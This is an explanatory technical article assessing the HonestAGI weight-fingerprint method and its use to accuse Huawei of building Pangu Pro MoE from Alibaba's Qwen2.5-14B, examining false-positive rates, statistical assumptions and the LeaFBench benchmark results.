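# Critiques of the HonestAGI fingerprint method in the Huawei Pangu–Qwen dispute

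## What HonestAGI measured and what it claimed

In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI accused the Chinese technology company Huawei of building one of its large language models, Pangu Pro MoE, from a smaller model by its competitor Alibaba, Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented Pangu Pro MoE as its own work, trained on its own chips. HonestAGI relied mainly on a statistic it called a fingerprint, which it computed from the numbers inside each model and compared between the two. Both companies had published these numbers. Huawei denied the accusation a day after it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, and critics soon questioned whether the fingerprint distinguishes copied models from independent ones.

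### The two models

A large language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. The numbers it learns in training, called weights or parameters, are stored in matrices arranged in layers. Each layer has two main parts, an attention mechanism and a feed-forward network. The attention mechanism moves information between tokens using the query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O) weight matrices. The Q and K matrices determine how strongly a token attends to each earlier token, the V matrix determines what information passes along, and the O matrix mixes the result back into the model's running computation. The feed-forward network processes each token separately.

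Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, meaning every token passes through the whole network. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts (MoE). Each of its layers has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of a single one, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Pangu Pro MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token. The experts are divided into eight groups, and each token goes to one expert in each group, which keeps the work evenly spread across chips. The team reports training the model on 13 trillion tokens with roughly 4,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors.

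The table below compares the team's figures with those for Alibaba's model, which come from the *Qwen2.5 14B* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and from a configuration file that a third party posted there.

| | Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 72 billion | 14.7 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 48 |
| Hidden size (numbers per token between layers) | 5,120 | 5,120 |
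| Query heads / key-value heads | 40 / 8 | 40 / 8 |
| Feed-forward part of each layer | 64 routed and 4 shared experts, each 1,344 wide | one network, 13,824 wide |
| Vocabulary size | 153,376 | 152,064 |

The attention parts have identical dimensions, so Alibaba's attention matrices would fit into Huawei's model without reshaping. That makes copying feasible, but it's weak evidence that copying happened. The Pangu Team say they simulated candidates with 40 to 64 layers and hidden sizes from 4,096 to 8,192, and chose these dimensions because they ran best on Ascend hardware.

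HonestAGI alleged upcycling, a kind of copying in which a developer builds a larger model, usually an MoE, from the weights of a smaller trained one and then trains it further. The practice is legitimate when the developer has the right to use the smaller model and discloses its use. Alibaba does this with its own models. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alibaba made the MoE model Qwen2-57B-A14B from the dense Qwen2-7B. It copied the dense model's feed-forward networks many times, shuffled the internal units of each copy, cut experts of the desired size out of the copies and reset half of each expert's parameters to random values. It then trained the result on another 4.5 trillion tokens. The larger model kept the smaller one's layer count, hidden size and attention heads.

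If Huawei had treated Qwen2.5-14B this way, Pangu's attention matrices would have started as copies of Qwen's, and its experts as reworked pieces of Qwen's feed-forward networks. The difference in feed-forward width would not have prevented this, since the recipe works for experts of any size.

### How the fingerprint works

Further training changes a model's weights, so a derived model's weights needn't match its parent's exactly. HonestAGI therefore looked for a coarser property that might survive further training. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), proposed the standard-deviation fingerprint, which compares models by how the spread of their weights changes from layer to layer.

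The method calculates the standard deviation of all the entries in a single matrix, such as Q in the first layer. In Qwen2.5-14B that matrix has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, so one value summarizes about 26 million weights. Repeating this for Q in all 48 layers gives a sequence of 48 values, *s*₁ to *s*₄₈. The K, V and O matrices give three more sequences, so the model's complete fingerprint has 192 values.

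Each sequence is then normalised to zero mean and unit variance:

*z*ₗ = (*s*ₗ − mean of *s*) / (standard deviation of *s*)

Only the shape of the curve remains, meaning which layers have an unusually wide or narrow spread compared with the rest of the same model. When two models have different numbers of layers, Yoon and colleagues stretch the shorter sequence by linear interpolation. For example, they compare a 28-layer model with a 48-layer one by reading the 28-point curve at 48 evenly spaced positions. This assumes that the spread changes smoothly with depth. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B both have 48 layers, so the central comparison needed no interpolation.

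The last step is the Pearson correlation between matching sequences from models A and B, which for normalised sequences of length *L* is

*r* = (1/*L*) × Σ *z*ₗ(A) × *z*ₗ(B)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 when the two curves have exactly the same shape. Pearson correlation ignores scale and offset, so the normalisation changes the plotted curves but not the scores. Each pair of models has four correlations, one per matrix type. Yoon and colleagues set no numerical threshold, but they treat high correlation across several matrix types as a sign of possible shared lineage, meaning that both models' weights descend from the same source.

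HonestAGI preferred attention matrices because biases and normalisation weights are easy to tamper with, and upcycling alters the feed-forward networks directly. Using standard deviations also makes the comparison robust to some simple attempts at disguise. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change its standard deviation, and multiplying every matrix in the model by the same factor doesn't change the shape of the curve. The tradeoff is that the method doesn't compare individual weights, so two completely different matrices can have the same standard deviation.

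Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail on models with fewer than a billion parameters, where they expect noisier standard deviations and more coincidental matches. Both models in the dispute are much larger than that.

### What the comparison found

Yoon and colleagues found correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B of 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. The two models' plotted curves were often impossible to tell apart.

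The Pangu–Qwen correlation of 0.927 looks like a clear outlier in the paper's grid of twelve models, where most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7 and even closely related models rarely passed 0.8. But the range of models tested is rather narrow. Of the fourteen listed in the paper's experimental setup, nine are Alibaba's and three belong to the Llama 3.1 family (two from Meta and one that NVIDIA derived from them). The other two are Pangu and OLMoE, an open MoE model. Correlations within the Qwen family ran from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. If so, similar methods can sometimes produce a score close to Pangu's without any copying of weights.

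The paper also notes that the correlation rises from Q to O, and argues that the very high O correlation is especially significant because output matrices usually change more than the others during further training. This reasoning seems backwards. If O changes the most, a model that inherited its weights and then trained on trillions of tokens should match its parent least well in O, but the match here is closest in O.

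To show that the fingerprint does pick up real descent, Yoon and colleagues turned to models with a documented parent:

- NVIDIA fine-tuned Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and the two models' curves are nearly identical.
- OpenR1-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker3-7B are community fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B with different aims, and both kept the parent's pattern.
- Alibaba upcycled Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B from the dense Qwen-1.8B, and the paper reports strong similarities between them despite the change of architecture.

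The Qwen1.5-MoE case is the most relevant because it involves the same kind of conversion that HonestAGI alleged against Huawei. All of these checks use pairs already known to be related. They are good evidence that the fingerprint can survive fine-tuning and, in one case, upcycling, but they provide no information about false positives, where the test labels independently trained models as related. The paper's only evidence on false positives is its twelve-model grid.

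It is also unclear how much training the pattern can withstand. Fine-tuning is light compared with training on the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei reports. Yoon and colleagues cite Pangu itself as evidence that the fingerprint is robust, because it persisted through all that training, which their conclusion puts at 15 trillion tokens. But that follows only if Pangu started from Qwen's weights, which is the point in dispute.

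Yoon and colleagues then compared the feed-forward networks, each of which contains three matrices called gate, up and down. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B again had very similar curves for all three. As a baseline, the team compared Qwen2.5-14B with Qwen2-57B-A14B, the MoE model that Alibaba had upcycled from Qwen2-7B, and found substantial differences. They concluded that the chance of such a match arising independently between a dense model and an MoE is "extremely low". The match is useful supporting evidence because it comes from a different part of the network. But one baseline pair can't support a probability estimate, and a mismatch between the two baseline models is unsurprising because they belong to different generations and have different depths (28 layers against 48).

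Pangu and Qwen use different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. To explain this difference, Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei gave random starting values to the tokens that had no counterpart in Qwen's vocabulary, but they do not test this guess.

### From correlation to accusation

In its strongest form, HonestAGI's argument is that models trained from scratch by different organisations, on different data and hardware, should end up with different layer-by-layer patterns. Models that descend from one another keep the pattern, even when a dense model becomes an MoE. HonestAGI reports that Pangu matches Qwen2.5-14B in all four attention matrices and in the feed-forward networks, and that its attention dimensions are exactly those that upcycling from Qwen2.5-14B would produce. On this argument, a match in every part examined is much harder to explain by chance than a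 single match, and upcycling followed by extensive further training explains all of these findings.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that independently trained models rarely produce similar curves. Critics disputed this premise with examples of unrelated pairs that also score high. If independent training often produces similar curves, the matches in Q, K, V and O may share a cause, such as a similar architecture or training recipe, rather than being separate coincidences.

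The paper's accusations also go beyond the origin of the weights. Yoon and colleagues allege fabrication in Huawei's technical report and potential copyright violation, and they suggest that the model's core contributors were probably aware of misconduct. They propose a motive, which is commercial pressure to show quickly what Ascend chips can do. A correlation between weights can't establish any of this. Even if the weights did descend from Alibaba's, whether Huawei broke a licence would depend on its terms and on what Huawei disclosed. The fabrication charge is more closely connected to the measurement, because a model upcycled from Qwen would contradict Huawei's claim that it trained its own.

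### The public dispute

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Yoon and colleagues submitted their paper to a preprint server on 2 July, and HonestAGI posted its analysis on GitHub on 4 July. In the post, HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (Zhang, 2025), an article for the news site TMTPost.

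Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied on 5 July. The lab said Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*. It also said that its team had made important advances in the model's architecture and that the model was the first large-scale one built entirely on Ascend chips.

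The lab said that the code for some basic components followed open-source examples from elsewhere in the industry and contained "portions of open-source code from other open-source LLMs". That wording comes from Zhang (2025), *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai. The lab added that it had strictly followed the licence requirements and marked the copyright declarations in its source files, and it called such reuse common practice. Reuters pointed out that the lab did not identify the other models.

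Huawei's admission about code is compatible with its denial about weights. Code specifies the computations a model performs, while training produces the weights, so a company can use another developer's published code and still train its own weights from scratch. A Qwen copyright notice in a source file is therefore evidence that Huawei used Alibaba's code, which is consistent with Huawei's statement, but it is not evidence about where the weights came from. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

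By 7 July the GitHub repository was gone, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* noted that the Wayback Machine web archive still held a copy. HonestAGI's material later returned to GitHub. A copy kept by the user sweetsky123, in *LLM-Fingerprint*, opens with a note that the earlier repository "inexplicably disappeared" and that this is a re-upload. The new version added more comparisons between the two models and mentioned messages from people who claimed to work on Huawei's team.

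The authorship of the analysis remains unconfirmed. The paper lists six authors under the name "Honest AGI Community" and declares no outside funding or competing interests. Reuters could not contact the group or find out who was behind it. TMTPost reported that whoever wrote the GitHub post claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The anonymity makes it hard to judge motives or to ask the group about its choices, such as which models it included in the grid. It matters less for the correlations, because both models' weights are public and anyone with the storage to load them can repeat the calculation.

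## The objection that unrelated models also correlate, and HonestAGI's replies

The main technical objection appeared within days, on social media and on Chinese forums such as Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Zhang reported for TMTPost that some commenters argued the standard deviation of a model's parameters isn't enough to determine whether two models are similar. A more specific version is that the same statistic is also high for models with no common origin, so a high score for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B proves little. Zhang's article doesn't name the commenters or give any model pairs or scores, and the figures behind the second claim can't be traced.

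The critics argue that something other than inherited weights could explain the average correlation of 0.927, even if HonestAGI's correlations are correct.

### Why unrelated curves can match

Each Pangu–Qwen correlation compares 48 pairs of numbers, however wide the models are. Extra weights in a matrix make its standard deviation more precise, but they don't add points to the curve. Yoon and colleagues appeal to this precision when they argue that models with billions of parameters give the method enough statistical power. If a matrix has 26 million entries that behave roughly like independent draws from a bell curve, the sampling error of its standard deviation is about 0.014%, so the bumps in HonestAGI's curves are real features of the models and not noise.

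Those 48 points probably carry less information than 48 separate measurements would, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar spreads, as the paper's interpolation step assumes. Statisticians often deal with this by estimating an effective sample size, the number of independent points that would be equally informative. If neighbouring values correlate at *a* in one series and *b* in the other, a common approximation is

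effective *n* ≈ *n* × (1 − *ab*) / (1 + *ab*)

With 48 layers and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring layers in both curves, this comes to about 5. A correlation based on 5 independent points has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, while one based on 48 points only has to exceed 0.28. The 0.9 is illustrative, since Yoon and colleagues don't report how strongly neighbouring layers correlate. If it were right, Pangu's Q score of 0.867 would fall just short of significance and the other three would pass.

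Yoon and colleagues say they assessed significance with p-values. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two curves were unrelated, and the standard calculation treats every layer as an independent observation. By that calculation, most pairs in their grid would be significant, because most scored between 0.3 and 0.7. A test that flags most pairs can't separate copied models from independent ones. To separate them, HonestAGI would have needed a null distribution, meaning the range of scores that the fingerprint gives to pairs known to be unrelated, and a threshold based on it, but the paper has neither.

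An invented example shows how a shared trend can produce a high score. Suppose two unrelated models with five layers have these spreads, in arbitrary units:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 22 | 26 | 28 | 34 |
| Model B | 40 | 45 | 47 | 53 | 55 |

Model A's values differ from their mean by −6, −4, 0, 2 and 8, and model B's by −8, −3, −1, 5 and 7. Multiplying these layer by layer and adding up the products gives 126. The squared differences add up to 120 for A and 148 for B, so

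*r* = 126 / √(120 × 148) ≈ 0.95

The changes from each layer to the next are 2, 4, 2 and 6 for A and 5, 2, 6 and 2 for B. These changes correlate at about −0.89, because B's tend to be small where A's are large. The two models share only a rise in spread with depth, yet they score higher than Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B do on average.

This doesn't show that Pangu and Qwen match for the same reason. Yoon and colleagues call the two plotted curves often indistinguishable, and a shared trend alone wouldn't make the small bumps line up. But that description fits some matrices better than others. The average squared gap between two normalised curves is 2(1 − *r*), which implies a typical gap of 0.23 standard deviations for O but 0.52 for Q, and a gap as large as Q's is easy to see on a plot. Correlating the layer-to-layer changes of the real models could have quickly separated the trend from the small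 bumps, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

Normalisation makes coincidental matches easier because it discards the level of each curve and the size of its swings. Spreads of 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 correlate perfectly with spreads of 0.020, 0.040 and 0.060, even though the first model's spread rises by only 10% while the second's triples. Normalisation does prevent a copier from hiding a match by rescaling the weights. But if nobody rescaled them, a derived model might well keep roughly its parent's actual spreads too, at least after light training. Publishing the raw values alongside the normalised ones would have given readers another way to distinguish a derived model from an unrelated one with a similar curve.

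Interpolation affects many of the scores that HonestAGI compares with the Pangu–Qwen score, but not that score itself. Stretching the 16-layer OLMoE to 48 points, for example, adds no information. It could raise the correlation, because it smooths the curve and so favours shared trends, or lower it, because it moves features that belong to a particular layer. A spike in the third layer of a short model ends up several layers deeper and no longer lines up with a spike in the third layer of a long one. If this misalignment is common, some of the low scores in the grid come from unequal depth, and Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B stand out partly because they are equally deep.

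Two independently trained models could have similar curves because they share architectural features or training settings. Yoon and colleagues accept that architecture matters, writing that the signatures reflect "fundamental architectural characteristics" as well as a model's training history. Training settings could matter because many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, while the updates from the data tend to make weights larger. The point at which these effects balance depends on the settings and on the strength of the updates at each depth, so two teams with similar designs and settings could plausibly end up with similar curves.

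*SeedPrints*, a 2026 paper on identifying models by the random seed behind their starting weights, makes a more general version of this criticism. It argues that existing fingerprints rely on signatures from training data, optimisation dynamics or hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before training), and become unreliable in large-scale pretraining. If the standard-deviation fingerprint is of this kind, two models trained separately in similar ways might match, and a copied model might stop matching its parent after enough training on new data.

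### HonestAGI's other pairs

HonestAGI's best answer to these criticisms is its own grid of model comparisons, in which most pairs scored far below 0.9. The simplest version of the objection, that the fingerprint finds a match almost everywhere, therefore looks wrong.

Similar training recipes also don't easily explain Pangu's resemblance to Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba's other models presumably share more of that model's recipe than Huawei's does, yet scores within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Qwen2.5-32B has the same hidden size and attention heads as the 14B model, though it has 64 layers. To explain why Pangu resembles Qwen2.5-14B more closely than other Qwen models do, critics have to rely heavily on Pangu having both the same attention dimensions and the same depth.

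The paper's list of models includes a pair that offers a good test of whether matching dimensions explain the high correlation. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B come from different companies, but both have 80 layers, a hidden size of 8,192, 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads. If matching dimensions were enough, they should score about as high as Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon and colleagues don't single out this pair, but they call Pangu–Qwen a clear outlier in the twelve-model grid. If the grid includes both models, the Llama–Qwen pair presumably scored lower, which would support HonestAGI. The paper also highlights a comparison of three 48-layer models, Pangu, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-30A3B, in which Pangu–Qwen2.5-14B stands out again. But Qwen3-30A3B has a hidden size of only 2,048, so the comparison controls for depth and not for width.

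The grid's 66 pairwise scores also depend on one another, because each of the twelve models appears in eleven pairs. One model with an odd curve can therefore lower eleven scores at once. Apart from Pangu, the models come from only three independent developers, Alibaba, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI (which made OLMoE). That gives three pairings of independent developers, and a null distribution needs many more.

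Even on generous assumptions, 66 pairs are too few to support a strong claim. Suppose the other 65 pairs were all unrelated, counted as independent tests, and scored lower than Pangu–Qwen. By a standard rule of thumb, seeing no false positives in *n* tests is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3/*n*, which here is 4.6%. Even at a rate of 2%, someone who searched 66 independent pairs for a high score would have a 74% chance of finding at least one false positive. This second calculation is relevant if HonestAGI noticed the pair while scanning the grid, because the other 65 comparisons then count as well. If the group already suspected this pair, for example because of the identical dimensions, it made only one test.

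### The V and O matrices

HonestAGI used its README, the introductory page of a GitHub repository, to respond to feedback. In the re-uploaded version, Yoon and colleagues concede that one or two types of overlap can be coincidental and that "some models may have overlap in V and O matrices". They reply that Pangu's overlap extends beyond one or two types.

The concession matters more than HonestAGI suggests, because Pangu matches Qwen best on the V and O matrices, at 0.939 and 0.973. If unrelated models sometimes overlap there, those scores are weaker evidence than they look, which is another reason to doubt that the O correlation is especially significant. V and O also make up half of the 0.927 average, and without them it falls to about 0.90.

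V and O are not separate measurements either, because a token's information passes through V and then O. Doubling every value in V (including its bias) and halving every value in O therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged. Q and K are linked in the same way, since the model multiplies their outputs together to compute how strongly one token attends to another. Training tends to keep linked matrices roughly in balance, so whatever affects how one varies across layers will often affect the other. It may be more accurate to treat the four correlations as two pieces of evidence, and even those two come from the same attention mechanism.

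### The added comparisons

The README also compares other parts of the models, with plots but no written correlation scores. It starts with the QKV biases, short lists of learned numbers that some models add to the query, key and value results. Yoon and colleagues found nearly identical patterns in Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B for all three biases, with a spike in the early layers and flatter values afterwards. They consider this especially significant because QKV biases were a distinctive feature of Qwen models up to version 2.5, while most open models, including Qwen3, have dropped them.

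Pangu's use of these biases suggests that Huawei followed Qwen's design, but like the copyright notice in Huawei's code, it is not evidence about where the weights came from. The similar pattern across layers is more relevant, since the values come from training. But an early spike might be normal for any model with QKV biases. To rule that out, HonestAGI would have to compare Pangu with models that other developers trained from scratch with QKV biases, and HonestAGI says few current models have them. Older Qwen models would be a partial substitute.

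HonestAGI also compared the attention normalisation weights, which rescale each of the 5,120 numbers representing a token before it enters the attention mechanism. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B again followed similar trends, unlike Qwen2-57B-A14B and Qwen3-30A3B. Neither of the latter two is a close control, since Qwen2-57B-A14B has 28 layers, Qwen3-30A3B is much narrower, and both come from Alibaba. The README describes the match as "parallel initialization patterns and convergence behaviors", but the curves run across the layers of finished models, so they don't directly show how the weights started out or changed during training.

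HonestAGI later relied on biases and normalisation weights, which its paper had avoided as easy to manipulate. This is consistent, because the risk of manipulation only makes a mismatch hard to interpret. A copier could have caused a mismatch deliberately but would have no reason to create a match.

The third addition is an analysis of activations, the numbers a model produces while processing text. Yoon and colleagues ran about 8 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, through the models, in 1,000 batches of 8 passages with 1,024 tokens each. They measured the overall size of the activations at each layer, normalised the results as before, and found that Pangu was still similar to Qwen. They labelled this analysis as ongoing.

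This is the weakest of the additions, because activations commonly grow with depth in most current language models, where each layer adds its output to a running total. Yoon and colleagues note this in the README, in a comment below the result. As in the invented example, two rising curves correlate because both rise. The comparison would be informative only if Pangu and Qwen also shared smaller deviations from that growth.

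For more MoE comparisons, the README directs readers to the discussion in issue 8 of HonestAGI's repository, which covers Qwen 1.5 MoE and Qwen 2 MoE. These models were upcycled from dense models, so comparing them with those dense models can't show how often independent models match. The paper's own checks on models with a known parent have the same limitation.

HonestAGI also cites claims from people who say they have inside knowledge. Posts in two other threads alleged that Huawei's team had changed the model's vocabulary, and HonestAGI suggests that the purpose was to hide the copying. This would explain why the two vocabularies differ, but the difference isn't evidence for HonestAGI's theory, because an identical vocabulary would also have looked like copying. Other messages alleged that an unreleased model, Pangu Ultra MoE, was very similar to DeepSeek-V3, from another Chinese developer.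 Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify these messages or the senders' identities.

### Whether the matches are independent evidence

HonestAGI's overall reply is that there are "TOO MANY coincidences": the attention matrices, the feed-forward networks, the biases and the normalisation weights all match. This argument is more persuasive if the matches are independent. Suppose each of four comparisons has a 10% chance of matching in unrelated models. The chance that all four match is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 10 if a single common cause decides them all.

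The correlations in different components probably share some causes. Every comparison runs across the same 48 layers of the same two models, and depth, width and training settings affect all the components. Some components are also mathematically linked. For instance, doubling the normalisation weights and halving the Q, K and V matrices leaves the attention result unchanged. Adding more components therefore adds less evidence than the length of HonestAGI's list suggests. Copying would produce matches in all the components, as HonestAGI's theory predicts, but a sufficiently similar design and training recipe might produce them too.

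The dependence is probably only partial, however. HonestAGI's concession implies that some models overlap in V and O but not in Q and K. If so, Pangu's scores for Q and K add some evidence. How much they add depends on how often unrelated models that match in V and O also match in Q and K. Measuring that would take many more independently trained models than HonestAGI compared.

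## How often the fingerprint errs when tested on many models

HonestAGI's grid of twelve models was too small to measure a false-positive rate. LeaFBench, a benchmark for methods that trace one language model to another, provided a better test in August 2025. In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran eight methods on it, including the standard-deviation fingerprint, which they call PDF (Parameter Distribution Fingerprint). PDF separated related models from unrelated ones almost perfectly, but LeaFBench contains no pair that closely resembles Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B.

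### What LeaFBench tests

The benchmark starts from seven base models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Gemma-2-2B and TinyLlama-1.1B. For each one, Shao and colleagues collected derivatives from Hugging Face, including fine-tuned models, quantized models (weights stored at lower precision), merged models (weights blended from several models) and distilled models (trained to imitate a larger model). A base model and its derivatives form a lineage, and two models count as related if they belong to the same one.

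LeaFBench compares each of its 149 entries with 13 source models, which gives 1,937 pairs. This number is misleading for a method that uses only weights, because 84 of the entries are instruction-tuned models run with a different prompt, sampling setting or similar change that leaves the weights the same. The other 65 entries have distinct weights and make 845 pairs, of which 123 are related and 722 unrelated. The related pairs include 13 trivial ones, in which a source model is compared with itself.

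Four of the benchmark's metrics matter most here:

- The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
- Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the method classifies correctly.
- The detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of related pairs that the method finds when the threshold lets through 1% of unrelated pairs. The 1% is a choice of threshold and not a measured error rate.
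- The Mahalanobis distance is the gap between typical scores for related and unrelated pairs, relative to how much the scores vary.

### How the fingerprint scored

Shao and colleagues compared HonestAGI's method with three others that need access to a model's internals. HuRef compares products of weight matrices, chosen so that reordering the model's internal units doesn't change them. REEF runs the same text through both models and compares their activations. The gradient method compares statistics of the gradients, the values used to adjust each weight during training.

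| Method | AUC | Accuracy | Related pairs found at 1% false positives | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation fingerprint | 0.995 | 0.996 | 99.2% | 1.741 |
| HuRef | 0.994 | 0.992 | 94.3% | 3.154 |
| REEF | 0.896 | 0.892 | 63.4% | 2.091 |
| Gradient | 0.798 | 0.812 | 37.4% | 0.672 |

The accuracy column makes the weaker methods look better than they are, because a test that called every pair unrelated would be right about 85% of the time. The gradient method was less accurate than such a test.

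HonestAGI's detection rate works out to 122 of the 123 related pairs, and its accuracy works out to about three mistakes across all 845 pairs. Even if all three were false positives, the false positive rate would be only 0.4%. The related pair it missed seems to involve a fine-tuned version of TinyLlama, the only source model for which the fingerprint's AUC fell below 1, to 0.877. Yoon and colleagues expected their method to become unreliable for models slightly smaller than TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters.

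The benchmark also helps show how much further training the fingerprint can survive. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder-14B by training Qwen2.5-14B on about 5.5 trillion more tokens, and its fingerprint still matched Qwen2.5-14B more closely than any unrelated model's did. This is some evidence against the concern in *SeedPrints* that a copied model might stop matching its parent after large-scale training, although Huawei reports training Pangu on more than twice as many tokens.

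HonestAGI's method ranks pairs very well, but its one weakness in the table is a fairly low Mahalanobis distance. The gap between the two groups is narrower than HuRef's relative to the spread of the scores, so a badly chosen threshold would be more likely to cause errors.

These figures come from a single experiment. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Ruichong Zhang, 2025) proposed a competing test, and a January 2026 version written with Goldstein repeats the LeaFBench figures. *SELF* (2025), which proposes another weight-based fingerprint, reran part of the benchmark on its 65 distinct models. It reported an AUC of 0.987 for HuRef and 0.878 for REEF, close to the original results, but did not rerun HonestAGI's method.

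### What this means for the objection

On LeaFBench, derivatives nearly always scored higher than unrelated models. This is strong evidence against the general claim that the statistic can't separate related models from unrelated ones, though critics may well be right that some unrelated pairs have high correlations.

The two comparisons between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 are especially useful because the models come from different companies but have the same attention dimensions and depth (32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096, 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads). With either model as the source, every derivative still scored above every unrelated model, including the other one.

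However, these two lineages also had the smallest Mahalanobis distances of the seven, at about 1.4 for Llama and 1.2 for Mistral, compared with 2.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. HuRef, by contrast, had its largest distance for Mistral. The small distances may arise because matching dimensions raise the fingerprint's score between unrelated models, though by less than real descent does. The distances alone can't confirm this, since they also depend on how much the derivatives' scores vary.

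The fingerprint also perfectly separated Qwen2.5-7B from Qwen2.5-14B, which LeaFBench treats as separate lineages. Alibaba released both in the same generation, and they presumably share much of their data and training recipe. So a shared recipe doesn't seem to be enough for a match either, at least between models of different depths (28 and 48 layers).

Critics can still argue that the combination of shared attention dimensions, depth and QKV biases matters, because Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B share all three and no unrelated pair in LeaFBench does.

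### Why the Pangu case remains open

The 722 unrelated pairs provide much less evidence than 722 independent tests would. The method works because derivatives of the same base model have similar fingerprints, so comparing thirteen versions of Llama-3.1-8B with eight versions of Mistral-7B is close to repeating one comparison many times. Seven lineages give only 21 separate pairings. By the rule of thumb used earlier for HonestAGI's grid, even zero false positives in 21 independent tests would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 14%.

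The perfect result for Qwen2.5-14B is also limited because every unrelated model it was compared with was much shallower. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, while the other six base models have between 22 and 32. LeaFBench therefore provides no null distribution for the relevant comparison, which is between Qwen2.5-14B and an independently trained model of the same depth.

LeaFBench also leaves out the kind of derivation that HonestAGI alleged. Zhang and Goldstein point out that the benchmark has no pruned models (made by removing parts of a larger model) and no upscaled models (made by enlarging a smaller one). Its seven base models are all dense and much smaller than Pangu. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often the fingerprint misses an upcycled MoE or wrongly matches a dense model with an MoE trained from scratch.

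LeaFBench's detection rate uses a threshold fitted to the benchmark's own pairs, and another set of models might need a different one. Zhang and Goldstein note that similarity scores need calibration before anyone can interpret them. The summary metrics also don't include the correlation that the threshold corresponds to, so readers can't tell from them whether Pangu's average of 0.927 would count as a match.

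Suppose it would, and suppose the benchmark's rates carried over. The probability of shared lineage would still depend on how likely it was before the test. Take 10,000 pairs of models, 5% of which share a lineage:

- Of the 500 related pairs, the test flags 99.2%, or 496.
- Of the 9,500 unrelated pairs, it flags 1%, or 95.
- Of the 591 flagged pairs, 496 are related, which is about 84%.

An 84% chance is substantial evidence, but about one in six accusations based on the test alone would still be false. If the false-positive rate were 5% for pairs with the same depth and dimensions, the test would flag 475 unrelated pairs, and the chance that an accusation is correct would drop to about 51%.

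The starting probability matters just as much. With the benchmark's rates, a match would raise a starting probability of 50% to 99%. The identical dimensions of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B are a reason to start above 5%, because upcycling would produce them. But if matching dimensions also make false positives more common, they make a fingerprint match weaker evidence of copying.

### False positives in other methods

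Methods that compare activations have a more obvious problem with false positives. REEF relies on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of whether two models treat the same inputs as similar to each other. For each model, it builds a table of similarities between every pair of inputs, centres the table so that its rows and columns average zero, and then compares the two tables. If *K* and *L* are the centred tables,

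CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Because the tables depend only on the inputs, the two models can have different widths.

Ruichong Zhang applied REEF to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Meta and Alibaba developed separately, and found scores above 0.8 in the first few layers. The suggested explanation is that models trained on tens of trillions of tokens come to represent text in similar ways. High scores in a few early layers don't necessarily mean that the full method would judge the models to be related, and Zhang was arguing for a rival method. But LeaFBench also suggests that REEF has trouble separating related models from unrelated ones, since its AUC was only 0.824 with the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B as the source model.

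*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher CKA scores between unrelated models: 0.857 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM4-9B, and 0.907 for ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B. But Llama-2-7B-chat scored only 0.37 with Amber and 0.42 with OpenLLaMA-7B, two models that other teams trained from scratch with Llama 2's architecture.

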